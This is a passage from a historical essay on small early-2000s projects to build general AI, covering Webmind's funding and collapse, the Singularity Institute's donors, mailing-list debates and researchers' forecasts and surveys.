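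Goertzel, Yudkowsky and Voss all assumed that a small project could build general AI soon. This was the claim that most needed checking, and their agreement adds little to the case for it. Each had a rival design to promote, but their criticisms are more informative because all three badly wanted general AI to be close and still thought the other designs lacked something essential.

None of the projects had a working general intelligence to compare with the others' designs. Webmind had left a large amount of code and Voss had a prototype, while DGI existed only on paper. They could still have tested some of their disagreements on a small scale. For example, Goertzel could have trained one copy of a learning program on market prices and then on financial news, and another copy only on the news. If the first copy learned to use the news faster, he would have had evidence that an AI could learn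 from the Internet in steps.

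## How investors and donors judged the projects

Goertzel's company, Intelligenesis (later Webmind Inc.), raised about $20 million in all. Its investors could test his claims more easily than the mailing-list critics could, because they could ask to see the program run before investing. Most seem to have expected to profit from something other than general AI.

Much of what is known about the investors comes from Goertzel. A week after the company closed, Goertzel (2001) described in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* how it had raised and lost its money. He named some investors but gave no amounts.

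| When | Who | How they came to invest |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1998 | The family of Lisa Pazer, a co-founder | Seed money, enough for about three months |
| 1998 | Wealthy readers of a Wall Street Journal column, among them the psychologist Frank Mosca; also Terry Marks, another psychologist | The column described the company |
| Late 1998 | A friend of Goertzel | A last-minute loan |
| Early 1999 | A small venture capital firm in Chicago | One partner was a friend of Pazer's brother-in-law |
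| From 1999 | Andy Siciliano, a retired banker, with his friends and associates, including an Asian financier | Siciliano became chief executive |

### What the investors thought they were buying

Pazer, a former Wall Street analyst, had watched one group of analysts study charts and numbers while another read the news. She asked Goertzel whether his software could combine the two, and he told her that this would be easy compared with building human-level intelligence. The company therefore planned to sell market predictions while it built a thinking machine.

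The technology journalist John Rogers reported Intelligenesis's sales pitch before the product's launch. The company had taken five trading models that used only numbers and added information that Webmind extracted from text. It claimed that profits rose by between 300% and more than 1,100%, and that the share of winning trades rose from 57% to about 84%. Rogers did not give the profits themselves, and the percentages mean little without them, since a rise from $1,000 to $4,000 is also 300%. The new models also traded much less often, so a few lucky trades could have affected the results more.

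Goertzel thought that a couple of investors besides Mosca, who had his own theory of the mind, and Marks understood what he was trying to do. He wrote that most of the others invested because his team "looked like really smart people doing really cool stuff" in the middle of the Internet boom. A partner in the Chicago firm recommended the company to others as "the best cocktail party investment you'll ever see", since they would be rich if it succeeded and could tell people they had been in on an interesting swindle if it failed.

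Investment money was unusually plentiful when the Chicago firm invested. Venture capitalists put a record $3.59 billion into companies in the first quarter of 1999, including $2.1 billion into Internet firms, according to Perdue (1999) in *Interactive Minds Closing Second Venture Catalyst Fund*. The Chicago investors wanted to put in more than Goertzel and his colleagues wanted to take. But Perdue also reported that new companies were finding it harder to get their first money because investors preferred larger deals. Goertzel and Pazer had looked for venture capital without success before her family helped.

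Even an investor who cared mainly about general AI could have thought that Goertzel would almost certainly fail. Suppose someone paid $100,000 for a thousandth of the company and believed that a thinking machine would make the company worth $100 billion. The share would then be worth $100 million, so the investment would break even if the chance of success were only one in a thousand.

Siciliano was the investor best qualified to judge the market predictions. According to the press release that announced his appointment (Intelligenesis, 1999), he had run foreign exchange trading at the Swiss bank UBS and arranged an exclusive deal between one of its predecessors and a company that forecast markets by computer. Nothing in his career had prepared him to judge a design for a mind, but his decision to join is the best sign that an expert took some part of the business seriously. However, when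 Goertzel and Pazer tried to persuade him to start an investment fund based on their predictions, he said he would rather do something with the Internet.

### What the money produced

In April 1999 Intelligenesis had more than 50 employees and planned to release version 1.0 of Webmind by the end of the year. It later grew to 130 employees, 60 of them in Brazil. Instead of releasing the program, the Brazilian team spent the autumn of 1999 and early 2000 rewriting its core, because the program's parts had grown too complex for the existing code.

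The team finished version 0.5 at the start of 2001. It was the first version in which all the modules worked together, and it ran across many machines. The program had more than 750,000 lines of Java code, and its knowledge of English words took up 8 gigabytes of memory.

Goertzel said the program was hundreds of times too slow for anyone to teach it seriously. He said it also had hundreds of adjustable settings that affected one another, such as how speculative its reasoning should be. The slowness made the settings much harder to get right, since each combination needed a trial run. Even ten settings with two possible values each would give 1,024 combinations.

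One of the Brazilian engineers then rewrote the most critical parts of the program's thinking in about 5,000 lines of C, which usually runs faster and gives programmers closer control of memory. Goertzel expected this and other changes to make the program several orders of magnitude faster, enough to start teaching it. He based this estimate on experiments, but nobody had yet run the complete system at that speed.

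Goertzel considered the thinking machine three-quarters finished and estimated that the rest would take $2 million and one to two more years. His own history of the project gives reason to doubt this. In 1999 he and his colleagues thought real intelligence was very close, but then had to rewrite the core. At the end of 2000 they thought they had basically finished the engineering, but then found that the program was too slow. In April 2001 Goertzel still thought most of the Java code would be useful, but by June he found the designs more useful than most of the code.

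The unfinished quarter also included some of the hardest work. Goertzel wanted "Baby Webmind" to learn what words meant from its own experience, so that it might understand moving house by comparing it with moving files between directories, but he admitted the team had not got this working. Without this ability, the program would have had much the same trouble with meaning that Yudkowsky saw in Cyc.

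The products were not a test of the thinking machine either, because none ran it directly. The AI Engine exported rules about how words and concepts were related, which Goertzel compared to a very good thesaurus. Simpler programs then used the rules to search or sort documents. The company sold its document sorter to a few customers, including the US office of a large Swiss bank and a firm that reported what people wrote online about particular companies. Goertzel claimed that the sorter was 98% accurate, against 40–60% for its competitors, but even if correct, this figure measured only document sorting.

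The Market Predictor was harder to sell because potential buyers had met too many frauds and too many clever people who had fooled themselves. In its bankruptcy announcement, Webmind Inc. said the program was running a small hedge fund and had made a healthy profit while markets fell. Two months later, Goertzel described its record as 11 months of "paper trading", in which a program makes pretend trades at real prices. The two statements may refer to different trials, but neither came with figures an outsider could check.

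### The collapse and Goertzel's explanation

In the summer of 2000 an overseas media company agreed to invest several million dollars, use Webmind's software and help to sell it abroad. After eight months of negotiation over details, it pulled out while the two companies were arranging to transfer the money. Siciliano's friends offered to invest instead, but much of their investment fell through when a minor scandal about one of them reached the news. Webmind Inc. closed on 2 April 2001. Many of the Brazilian programmers had not known how bad things were until they got an e-mail from New York saying it was their last day.

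Goertzel blamed bad luck and a long list of mistakes. The company had not found an attractive product to make from its AI research, had marketed its good products badly, and had been slow to charge customers for the weeks its engineers spent helping them. He wished he had asked for five years of funding at the start, as companies that design computer chips sometimes do. He did not think the team could have built the thinking machine faster without already knowing what it learned along the way.

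Goertzel had written in *Waking Up* that Webmind Inc. would still be in business if its main backer had not withdrawn. By June he was harsher, writing in *Cognitive Bioscience*, a message to the SL4 list, that the company "never had a credible business model" (Goertzel, 2001). If so, the media company's money would probably only have delayed its closure. He also accepted substantial responsibility for the technical failures, above all the choice of a Java framework that never ran fast enough.

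In the same message, Goertzel explained why the company had turned away from finance in 1999. He wrote that investors then valued financial funds at about twice their earnings and Internet companies at "infinity times earnings". The company therefore set aside its prediction software and made tools for managing information on the Internet, just before that market collapsed. Because investors' enthusiasm had influenced what the company built, it was hardly an independent check on whether that was the right thing to build.

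Goertzel noticed that staff who worked on the AI Engine thought it ridiculous to stop at that point, while some of the others were annoyed that it had used up so much time and money. He compared the engineers to a team that had built all of the first rocket except its nosecone and had to explain to its backers why it did not fly yet. The engineers knew the program best, but they had also spent years on it. Their colleagues had just lost their jobs, partly because of what it cost.

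A few dozen Brazilians and a handful of Americans kept working on the program without pay. Their persistence is better evidence of belief than anything the investors did during the boom, since they understood the design and were giving up income to work on it. But two other engineers found Webmind too complicated and left to build their own thinking machines, and one of them expected to finish in three months. Such confidence was evidently common among people close to the work, whichever design they preferred.

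The media company never explained its decision, but Goertzel suspected that it was reacting to the state of the American technology market. Investors were abandoning Internet companies of every kind at the time, so their withdrawal from Webmind is weak evidence against its design. The team's slow progress is better evidence. Goertzel conceded that the business would have succeeded if the program had been able to hold a human-level conversation by early 1999, but two years later it was still too slow to be taught.

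### From a thinking machine to gene data

That April, Goertzel appealed for money to people interested in the science itself. By June he could also offer them a business, Cognitive Bioscience, a new company with about a dozen former Webmind employees. It would apply the technology to gene-expression data, which measure how active different genes are in a cell.

Goertzel asked members of SL4 for anything from $1,000 to $1 million. He first aimed to raise $100,000, enough to pay six Brazilian engineers for six months to build a prototype. With $1 million, he expected the company to be profitable within about a year and to have revenues of $20–80 million or more in 2003. The forecast was ambitious, since the company had no product and his previous company had just failed for lack of sales.

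Biology also suited his long-term plan. An AI without a body is at a disadvantage in learning about the everyday world, but this matters less with molecular data, most of which people have no common sense about either. He thought source code was a very poor subject for a "baby AI" to start with, because it consists largely of processes instead of data. Yudkowsky had taken the opposite view in "The Plan to Singularity", calling source code the natural domain of AI and its "ancestral savannah".

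Goertzel also set up a nonprofit, the Real AI Institute, for anyone who preferred to donate to pure research. He did not expect much from it. His early inquiries suggested that a biotechnology company would be much easier to fund, even though he was asking an audience that wanted general AI.

### The Singularity Institute's donors

The Singularity Institute began accepting donations six days after Webmind closed. It sold nothing and offered donors no financial return. In a notice to the Foresight Institute, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote that its long-term purpose was "to directly implement the Singularity" by designing, developing and teaching a seed AI. Donating was therefore a clearer sign of support for that goal than buying shares in Webmind. Donors did not necessarily expect success, because someone who thought the goal important enough might support even a small chance of reaching it.

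The institute took in very little money in 2000. Timelines lists its tax return for that year as a Form 990-EZ, which the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990 and Form 990-EZ* (2000) reserved for organisations with receipts below $100,000 and assets below $250,000. The institute's receipts in its first five months were therefore less than half of one percent of what Webmind raised over its lifetime.

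The institute spent money mainly on Yudkowsky's time. In *Research Fellowship rules?*, written a week after the founding, Yudkowsky (2000) asked other list members what paperwork he would need to receive a fellowship instead of a salary. He added that the institute would not be ready for a project with several programmers for a while.

Brian and Sabine Atkins, who had founded the institute with Yudkowsky, were also its main backers. In November 2002 Brian Atkins announced that they could no longer afford to support it. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, quoted the announcement, in which Atkins stressed that they were stopping because of their own finances and still thought the institute well worth helping. Their withdrawal, like the media company's from Webmind, was not a judgement on the design. It left Yudkowsky looking for another way to pay for his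 research.

The Singularity Institute stayed small for several more years. In *SIAI*, Brandon Reinhart (2011) reviewed its tax returns from 2002 onwards and found that it had paid Yudkowsky research grants each year from 2002 to 2004 and had about $32,000 left at the end of 2004. In May 2004, the institute asked major donors to match up to $10,000 in gifts towards a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky, and the first had pledged $2,000 (*The SIAI Voice*, 2004).

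"The Plan to Singularity" had been more hopeful. Yudkowsky expected to start with one or two full-time developers, probably funded by private foundation grants, and then to employ a couple of dozen people. He thought a team that size could probably build the AI given unlimited time, though perhaps not by 2010. He hoped the Singularity would later become a popular cause among Silicon Valley millionaires. In its early years the institute depended entirely on individual donors, and it cancelled its programming language, Flare, in 2003.

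Wealthy donors did eventually contribute. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the payment company PayPal, matched $100,000 in donations between December 2005 and February 2006. By Reinhart's count, he and two other large donors gave a total of $323,000 in 2007. Yudkowsky was earning about $80,000 a year by the time the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) interviewed the institute's staff. The largest donors listed in MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* include Thiel's foundation, the Skype developer Jaan Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum.

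Much of this later money paid for different work. From 2013 the institute concentrated on the mathematics of Friendly AI, and its stated mission was to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a good effect. Those gifts are therefore poor evidence of what donors thought of the original plan for a small team to build a seed AI.

The institute also became one of Goertzel's backers, although Yudkowsky had told him in 2002 that he was doing everything wrong. The institute made him its director of research in 2007, and according to Timelines, its grant helped to start OpenCog in 2008 from code and designs that his company Novamente had donated.

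## What academic AI researchers said when asked

Declan McCullagh's article in Wired brought the Singularity Institute's work to a much wider audience eleven days after the institute began accepting donations. It included comments from AI researchers on "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's new essay about making a self-improving AI benevolent. One researcher, whom McCullagh did not name, dismissed the essay as worthless speculation and asked to be called when there was running code. Alon Halevy, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, said the hard part was reaching reasonable intelligence in the first place.

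These were the most direct comments AI researchers made about the institute's work at the time, but neither researcher was asked whether a small team could build a general AI within years. The essay assumed that somebody would build one. Halevy came closer to the question by implying that the institute was worrying about a problem that would arise only after a much harder one was solved. He did not say how long the harder one would take, and he was not reviewing Yudkowsky's design for a seed AI. The other researcher was anonymous, so readers could not tell how much he or she knew about general AI.

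Yudkowsky answered McCullagh the same day in an e-mail that Leitl forwarded to the Extropians list. He did not object to the quotation, but he thought the article focused on him and left out his ideas. He wished McCullagh had described at least one of them, such as "probabilistic supergoals", the idea that an AI should treat even its highest goals as uncertain, so that readers who knew some cognitive science could form an opinion. Yudkowsky had not been to high school or college, and he wanted people to judge him by his work. He wrote that a hostile reaction from a distinguished scientist neither proves nor disproves a controversial theory.

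Yudkowsky's essay took time to judge. By his own figure it was 740 kilobytes, or roughly 120,000 words, the length of a long book. A researcher with no particular reason to expect it to be good could ask for a program instead. That test is quick, but it rules out good theories that nobody has implemented along with the bad ones.

### The argument over running code

On the Extropians list, Yudkowsky complained that he had to go through the incredulous stage again with the outside world, now that everyone in the transhumanist community knew he was for real. Leitl sided with the unnamed researcher. He replied that Yudkowsky was certainly a real person but that his project was not, and added, "Nothing convinces better than a killer demo."

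Adrian Tymes, another member of the list, agreed with Leitl. He added that many months earlier he had offered to help write part of Flare, the institute's planned programming language, and Yudkowsky had asked him to wait for notes that never came. Tymes wrote that either Yudkowsky was managing his information badly or the notes did not exist, and that both were bad signs. Tymes, who had built complex systems himself, thought people who keep a design in their heads can easily deceive themselves about how complete it is. He had noticed the errors in his own plasma engine calculator only after posting it to the list.

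Tymes thought the project had promise. He also thought a good response to the sudden publicity might make the difference between a friendly Singularity around 2005–2010 and an unfriendly one around 2030 or later, though he put the chance of that at a few percent at best.

Yudkowsky replied within half an hour that nobody could start implementing Flare until the institute had at least one full-time person to run the project. Its only full-time worker was Yudkowsky himself, who was still busy with "Friendly AI". He added that after he visited Webmind, Goertzel had asked him how to make the program friendly using its existing architecture, and he had written a paper, with diagrams, in about a week. Then Webmind closed, and he lost what would have been his first test case on a real program.

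Yudkowsky had told McCullagh that the institute needed money before it could write code, and had asked how anyone would know it was worth funding if it did nothing in the meantime. Tymes wrote that Yudkowsky would remain the only full-time worker until he made it possible for others to help. To do that, he should publish running code, or at least pseudocode (an outline of a program in near-ordinary language), with no step that amounted to "undefined magic happens here". This was harder to dismiss than a demand for a finished program, because Yudkowsky had spent his time on a very long essay and pseudocode would also have taken only time.

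Brian Atkins wrote that evening that the Flare programming language was next on the list after "Friendly AI". The institute hoped to do the preliminary work over the summer and then hand the project to a full-time manager, but it did not plan to rely on Flare. A working version would therefore have been very little evidence that the institute could build general AI, though it would have shown that the institute could finish a piece of software.

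The argument lasted several more days. Yudkowsky gave an example of the programming he had in mind, a program that assembled his web pages from labelled fragments of code. Matthew Gingell told him that this was an ordinary tool called a macro preprocessor. Gingell said Yudkowsky should leave the list and "accomplish something that can speak for itself", or else get used to questions about his vision. Yudkowsky answered that he was happy to take questions about the parts he had written up, but he expected that if he dropped everything to document Flare, people would complain about the next undocumented part.

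Gingell then withdrew because he was interested in Flare, not in "Friendly AI". He compared the essay to a discussion of what kind of airbag to put on an imaginary hydrogen bomb, which was much the same point Halevy had made more politely.

The critics were right that a program would have been better evidence than an essay, but working code alone would not have settled much. Webmind had plenty of working code when the company failed, and EURISKO's victories had not persuaded Hanson that self-improvement would take off. Nobody in the argument asked for the most informative demonstration, which would have been a small program that got measurably better at some task by rewriting itself, then used that gain to find another improvement.

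### The Stanford symposium

A year earlier, on 1 April 2000, Hofstadter held a symposium at Stanford where several well-known researchers discussed the future of machine intelligence before an audience of 700 to 800, according to Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, an eyewitness report named after the event. He was responding to 1999 books by Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for speech-recognition software. Both men had written that computers would surpass people in the coming century, according to Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online*.

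Mike Linksvayer, who attended and described the day to the Extropians list, heard two debates. One was about whether to give up dangerous technologies. In the other, Kurzweil and Moravec expected machine intelligence to develop quickly, while Koza and John Holland, the computer scientist who developed genetic algorithms, expected it to develop slowly.

Holland said that people understood very little about intelligence and would not get far without much better theory. He compared the problem to fusion power, on which governments had spent billions over five decades with little progress because the theory was not good enough. Kurzweil said that something like Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer power, also applied to software. When Holland asked him about this, Kurzweil mentioned only better development tools.

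Holland's objection applied to teams of any size, but one person might supply the missing theory. The following month Yudkowsky announced that the theory of general intelligence had arrived. Holland had not judged that theory, and there is no sign that anyone else on the panel did later.

Koza argued from computing power. As Linksvayer remembered it, Koza had tried several times to evolve programs that could do a tiny piece of human perception or thought, perhaps the equivalent of a second of brain activity. Each attempt took about 10¹⁵ operations, or months on an ordinary PC. Linksvayer was unsure of the details. He also noticed the obvious reply that once a program has learned something, anyone can copy it. Kurzweil made this point about his own software.

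Even the first search might have been feasible. Suppose that a mind needed a thousand such abilities and that a fast PC of the time performed a billion operations a second. One PC would need about 32 years to evolve them all, and a thousand PCs would need less than two weeks. It would be much harder to identify the thousand abilities, work out how to score each one, and make them work together.

Yudkowsky's target for 2010 was a superhuman mind, and the optimists at Stanford did not support his dates. In the part of the discussion transcribed in organism.earth's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*, Moravec said that robots would need thirty or forty years to go through four generations. The first, perhaps as early as 2010, would be comparable to a lizard, and the second, about ten years later, to a mouse. The third would rehearse its actions in a simulation of the world, and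 only the fourth would reason abstractly.

Someone also asked Kurzweil and Moravec whether people a century later, who knew how to make a thinking machine, could run it on a computer from 2000. Both seemed to think that computers of the day had too little power and storage. Linksvayer wondered why the program couldn't run very slowly, and Billy Brown replied on the list that a human-level AI would be useless if it ran a million times slower than a person. Yudkowsky disagreed, arguing that such an AI could still rewrite its own code and would run faster on next year's hardware.

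At Brown's speed, however, a programming job that takes a person a week would take the AI about 19,000 years. Yudkowsky suggested that the AI could use conscious thought only briefly, to supplement automatic processes. That might have helped a great deal, but nobody knew how to write those processes.

Hofstadter admitted to the audience that he had stacked the panel. By Linksvayer's account, he had not invited anyone who believed that intelligence requires a biological brain. The panel therefore had no serious naysayers, and its sceptics, Holland and Koza, disagreed with the others about speed. All of them were discussing what might happen by 2100, so their views are little evidence of how they would have judged a small team with a design and a ten-year deadline.

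### Reddy and Gelernter

Two more researchers expressed doubts that October at Carnegie Mellon University, at a conference on whether computers would help or hinder building a good world by 2050. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* described most of the speakers as true believers. They argued mainly about whether intelligent machines would obey people or destroy them. Kurzweil expected machines to match human intelligence by 2030, again well after Yudkowsky's target.

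Raj Reddy, the founder of the university's Robotics Institute, said that none of the predictions by Kurzweil, Moravec and Bill Joy, a computer scientist who feared such machines, would come true. He reasoned that society would not spend billions of dollars to create robots that exceeded human abilities. A small team that thought it could do so cheaply could have accepted this forecast about spending without changing its plans.

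David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale, had a more basic objection. He said a computer would not think until it could reproduce the full range of human mental life, including emotions and dreams, and that people would first have to work out "how to get it to hallucinate". He also rejected the comparison of mind and brain with software and hardware, because one person's mind cannot run on another's brain. If he was right, Webmind and Yudkowsky's seed AI both lacked something essential. But people's ability to think and dream does not show that a machine must dream in order to think, and Deep Blue had already shown that a computer could do at least one intellectual task, playing chess, very differently from a human.

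### Why researchers were wary of dates

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, told the same conference that people's task was to make the future, not to predict it. He had reason to be careful, because in 1957 he had said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took forty. In 1960 he wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". That set a deadline of 1980, though journalists around 2000 usually gave it as 1985.

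Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, checked the original sources and found that Simon's sentence was less extreme in context. Simon expected people to keep many jobs in which they had a comparative advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment. Context does not soften Marvin Minsky's best-known forecast, made in 1967, that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. By 1982 he was calling it one of the hardest problems science had ever undertaken, as American Heritage (2001) noted two months before the Wired article appeared.

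In 1970, Life magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Critics sometimes also cite this against him, but it is poor evidence because the article was full of errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald", and Minsky denied saying it.

I. J. Good's forecasts are the closest to Yudkowsky's because he was also predicting an intelligence explosion. In 1962 he guessed that it would come in 1978, after a project costing roughly $500 million. In 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years. Over those eight years, the wait he predicted had grown from 16 years to 24. Yudkowsky's date had moved closer, although there was no working program to explain the change.

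Muehlhauser found that by the mid-1970s most AI researchers had realised how hard the problem was and had become careful about dates. A later search for published forecasts of human-level AI found only three from between 1971 and 1992. Two were by Moravec, and all three extrapolated the growth of computing power. In 1984 senior researchers held a panel to warn their colleagues that exaggerated hopes for expert systems could end in an "AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding.

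Researchers also had their reputations to protect. The AI scientist Drew McDermott wrote in 1976 that the field had always been on the border of respectability, "and therefore on the border of crackpottery". Many researchers turned to narrower problems. Rodney Brooks, who became head of MIT's AI laboratory in 1997, complained that nobody talked about reproducing the whole of human intelligence any more, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a history in Communications of the ACM. Even a researcher who privately liked the idea had little to gain from praising an outsider with a target date.

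Andrew Lias, who had complained about this record on the Extropians list in October 2000, concluded that nobody could predict when the Singularity would happen. He said it might come by 2020, in 2520, or the next day. Leitl thought this went too far. Barring a catastrophe, he expected the probability to peak around 2020 or slightly later, and said he would be surprised if the Singularity had not happened by 2050.

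Leitl was one of Yudkowsky's harshest critics, yet the date he thought most likely was only about ten years later than Yudkowsky's. His forecast would have put him among the optimists at Stanford, which shows how unusual the list was.

The record of earlier AI forecasts was a good reason to discount Yudkowsky's and Goertzel's dates. Simon and Minsky had laboratories, students and working programs, and they were still wrong by decades. But that record mostly reflects researchers who were willing to give dates. Muehlhauser points out that most early AI publications gave none, so the typical researcher may always have been more cautious than Simon or Minsky.

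The experts were also unreliable when they dismissed an outsider. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the AI methods of the time would not lead to general intelligence. AI researchers mostly ignored or misrepresented him, and Muehlhauser judges that he was largely right. This partly supports Yudkowsky's complaint that people should look at the content. But Dreyfus had the advantage of criticising programs that existed, so anyone could check what he said about them.

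### Surveys before and after

Nobody is known to have surveyed AI researchers between 1998 and 2001, and comments from a few speakers cannot show what most researchers thought. The nearest earlier survey dates from 1972. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, reported the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. Human-level AI was expected within 20 years by 27 percent, in 20 to 50 years by 32 percent, and in more than 50 years by 42 percent. AI Impacts, a research group that collects such forecasts, notes that Michie said little about the method and that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself.

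The next known survey came 33 years later. The table gives the results collected in AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys*.

| Year | Who answered | Number | Median date for human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Computer scientists in or near AI | 67 | About 2022 |
| 2005 | Technology experts | 26 | 2085 |
| 2006 | People at AI@50, an AI conference | not given | Later than 2056 |
| 2007 | Apparently people interested in futurism | 888 | 2030–2050 |
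| 2009 | People at AGI-09, a conference on general AI | 21 | 2040 |

The differences between the surveys probably have as much to do with who answered as with when they were asked. The largest group was not made up of AI experts, and AI Impacts warns that several of the groups probably contained too many optimists. None of the medians is close to 2010. All the surveys asked when anyone would succeed, so a respondent who gave an early date might still have thought a team of ten had no chance.

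The 21 experts surveyed at AGI-09 were the most sympathetic that Yudkowsky and Goertzel could have hoped for, since many were trying to build general AI themselves. They gave a 10 percent chance that human-level AI would arrive by 2020. In 2001 Yudkowsky had given only about a 5 percent chance that the Singularity would come after that date. The respondents might have given earlier dates in 2001, before eight more years had passed without general AI, but their estimates would have had to be very different to match his.

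## What mainstream journals and conferences published

AI's main publications seem to have printed no critique of seed AI between 1998 and 2002. A researcher could dismiss the idea to a reporter in a sentence, but a journal critique would have had to set out the claim and argue against it, and referees would have checked the argument.

### The contents pages

*AI Magazine* is the quarterly of AAAI, the main American society of AI researchers. No title in its 20 issues from 1998 to 2002 contains "seed AI", "Webmind" or "Singularity", according to the contents lists in dblp, an index of computer science publications (*AI Magazine, Volume 19*, *Volume 20*, *Volume 21*, *Volume 22* and *Volume 23*). The terms are also absent from the titles of the technical papers at the society's 2000 conference (dblp's *17th AAAI / 12th IAAI 2000*) and the 12 articles in dblp's *Journal of Artificial Intelligence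 Research (JAIR), Volume 14*. The table gives the title in each list that comes closest to the subject.

| Publication | Year | Closest title |
|---|---|---|
| AI Magazine | 1998 | "AI Growing Up" |
| AI Magazine | 1999 | A two-page review of Moravec's book *Robot* |
| AI Magazine | 2000 | "What Does the Future Hold?" |
| AI Magazine | 2001 | "Human-Level AI's Killer Application: Interactive Computer Games" |
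| AI Magazine | 2002 | "Autonomous Mental Development", a workshop report |
| AAAI conference | 2000 | "Automatic Invention of Integer Sequences" |
| JAIR, volume 14 | 2001 | None |

Titles are a crude test because an article can discuss a subject its title doesn't name. The reviewer of *Robot* almost certainly discussed the idea of machines surpassing people. This sample also leaves out IJCAI, the main international AI conference, the other volumes of JAIR, and the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in those years. The sample shows that the small projects were not a regular topic, but someone may have mentioned them in passing.

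Editors did publish some ambitious work. They accepted "human-level AI" in a title, and in 1998 *AI Magazine* gave 25 pages to a Pentagon project on large knowledge bases. The paper on integer sequences was about automatic invention in mathematics, the field in which Lenat's program AM had become well known.

The field's leading journal had also published work on general intelligence ten years earlier. According to the journal's list of past papers, AIJ (2023), the January 1991 issue of *Artificial Intelligence* included an analysis of a program called Soar "as a basis for general intelligence". It also had 66 pages by Lenat and Feigenbaum on the thinking behind Cyc, followed by a 38-page critique from the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith. Yudkowsky and Goertzel never received a comparable critique from the mainstream, but Lenat was a well-known researcher with a program to discuss.

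In its description of the 2000 conference, AAAI wrote that AI had moved on from laboratory experiments with "general methods of intelligence" and now came up in almost every kind of software project. The description opened with a remark by John Durkin that people overestimate what a technology can do in a few years and underestimate what it can do in a few decades.

### Where the claims appeared

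Yudkowsky and Goertzel published mainly on their own websites, and announced and defended their work on mailing lists. Kurzweil and Moravec reached many more people with popular books, which newspapers covered. The Los Angeles Times' *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?* presented their case and several criticisms of it in March 1999. Bostrom's 1998 estimate of when computers would match the brain appeared in a futures studies journal that few AI researchers would have had reason to read.

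Bill Hibbard, a visualisation specialist at the University of Wisconsin, did publish three pages on superhuman AI in a computing periodical, *Computer Graphics*. *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001) appeared in a column that normally covered visualisation. Hibbard explained that Kurzweil's talk at a graphics conference the previous year had been so popular that the organisers invited him back the next day.

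Hibbard thought Kurzweil's forecast of intelligent machines in about 30 years was too optimistic, and expected them within about 100. He expected much more intelligent ones to follow shortly, because the machines would help with their own engineering. He discussed Kurzweil, Moravec and Joy but none of the small projects. His column is an exception to the silence about superhuman AI, but it was written for graphics specialists, so it doesn't show what AI referees would accept.

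Hibbard had proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces and voices, then building the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky eventually answered the column in a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophes, asking whether such an AI would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) objected that an AI able to control the galaxy could surely tell a smiley from a human face. That misses part of the problem, since an AI could tell them apart and still value both. Most of their argument took place online, some of it on SL4.

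Yudkowsky's 2002 draft of "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence" looked much more like an academic paper than his earlier design documents. It had an abstract and cited research in evolutionary psychology and neuroscience. Yudkowsky marked it as forthcoming in Goertzel's collection, *Real AI*, but Springer, an academic publisher, did not publish the book until 2007, under the title *Artificial General Intelligence*. Yudkowsky's target date for a superhuman AI was 2010.

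Goertzel had criticised the theory in detail, so the paper had been read before it went into the book. But the book was for people trying to build general AI, and one of them had chosen its contents, so the paper's inclusion was not evidence that the wider field took the theory seriously.

### Possible reasons for the silence

The builders may not have submitted papers, or referees may have rejected them. Researchers may not have heard of the projects, or may have seen nothing in them worth answering. Journals do not publish lists of rejected papers, so the evidence for each explanation is indirect.

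Yudkowsky's writing was hard to submit to a journal or conference. Papers at the 2000 AAAI conference were mostly six to eight pages long, and the articles in that volume of JAIR ran from 21 to 56 pages. His essay on Friendly AI was as long as a book. He could have tested one piece separately, but his theory made this difficult because it described intelligence as a system of interdependent parts, like a body that stops working without its heart.

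The other builders had commercial reasons to limit what they published. Voss kept some of his algorithms secret, and Goertzel spent most of his working time on a company that was trying to sell products. This suggests that they submitted few papers, if any.

The 2000 AAAI conference accepted 143 of the 431 papers submitted, or one in three, according to ConfIDent's *AAAI 2000* (2023), so rejection would have been ordinary. If papers on seed AI had the same chance as any other, the chance of two submissions both being rejected would be 44%, but the chance of ten all being rejected would be less than 2%. Rejection could therefore explain a long period without publications only if the builders submitted very few papers or referees were unusually hard on them. Referees probably would have been harder on a design that nobody had implemented.

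Before 2001 most AI researchers had probably never heard of Yudkowsky, although Minsky was on the Extropians list and could have read about seed AI there. Ignorance was a weaker excuse after McCullagh's Wired article in April 2001, which quoted Halevy among other researchers and identified him as an editor at JAIR. So at least one editor of a leading AI journal had heard of the institute's work, though perhaps only from a reporter's question.

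Halevy and the unnamed researcher in the same article are also the best evidence from the time that people who knew of the work thought it could wait, though two people can't represent a whole field. Yudkowsky's 2002 paper gives a more general reason to expect silence. He was puzzled that AI researchers had hardly reused any of EURISKO's ideas, and noted that the methods they did reuse, such as neural networks and search trees, were simple and useful by themselves. He guessed that they had ignored EURISKO because Lenat had not released the code and the design was too complicated to rebuild in an afternoon.

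Yudkowsky's own design had the same disadvantages and, worse, had no program. A researcher who found it interesting would have had little to try out, compare with other methods or build on.

The first explanation, that the builders submitted little, is the most likely one for Yudkowsky. Nobody answered him without being asked, probably because he had no program. If so, the silence is weak evidence about whether the claims were right, because journals would have passed over an unsubmitted, unbuilt design regardless of its quality. The silence did hurt the builders, who got most of their detailed criticism from mailing lists and from one another.

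### The first replies

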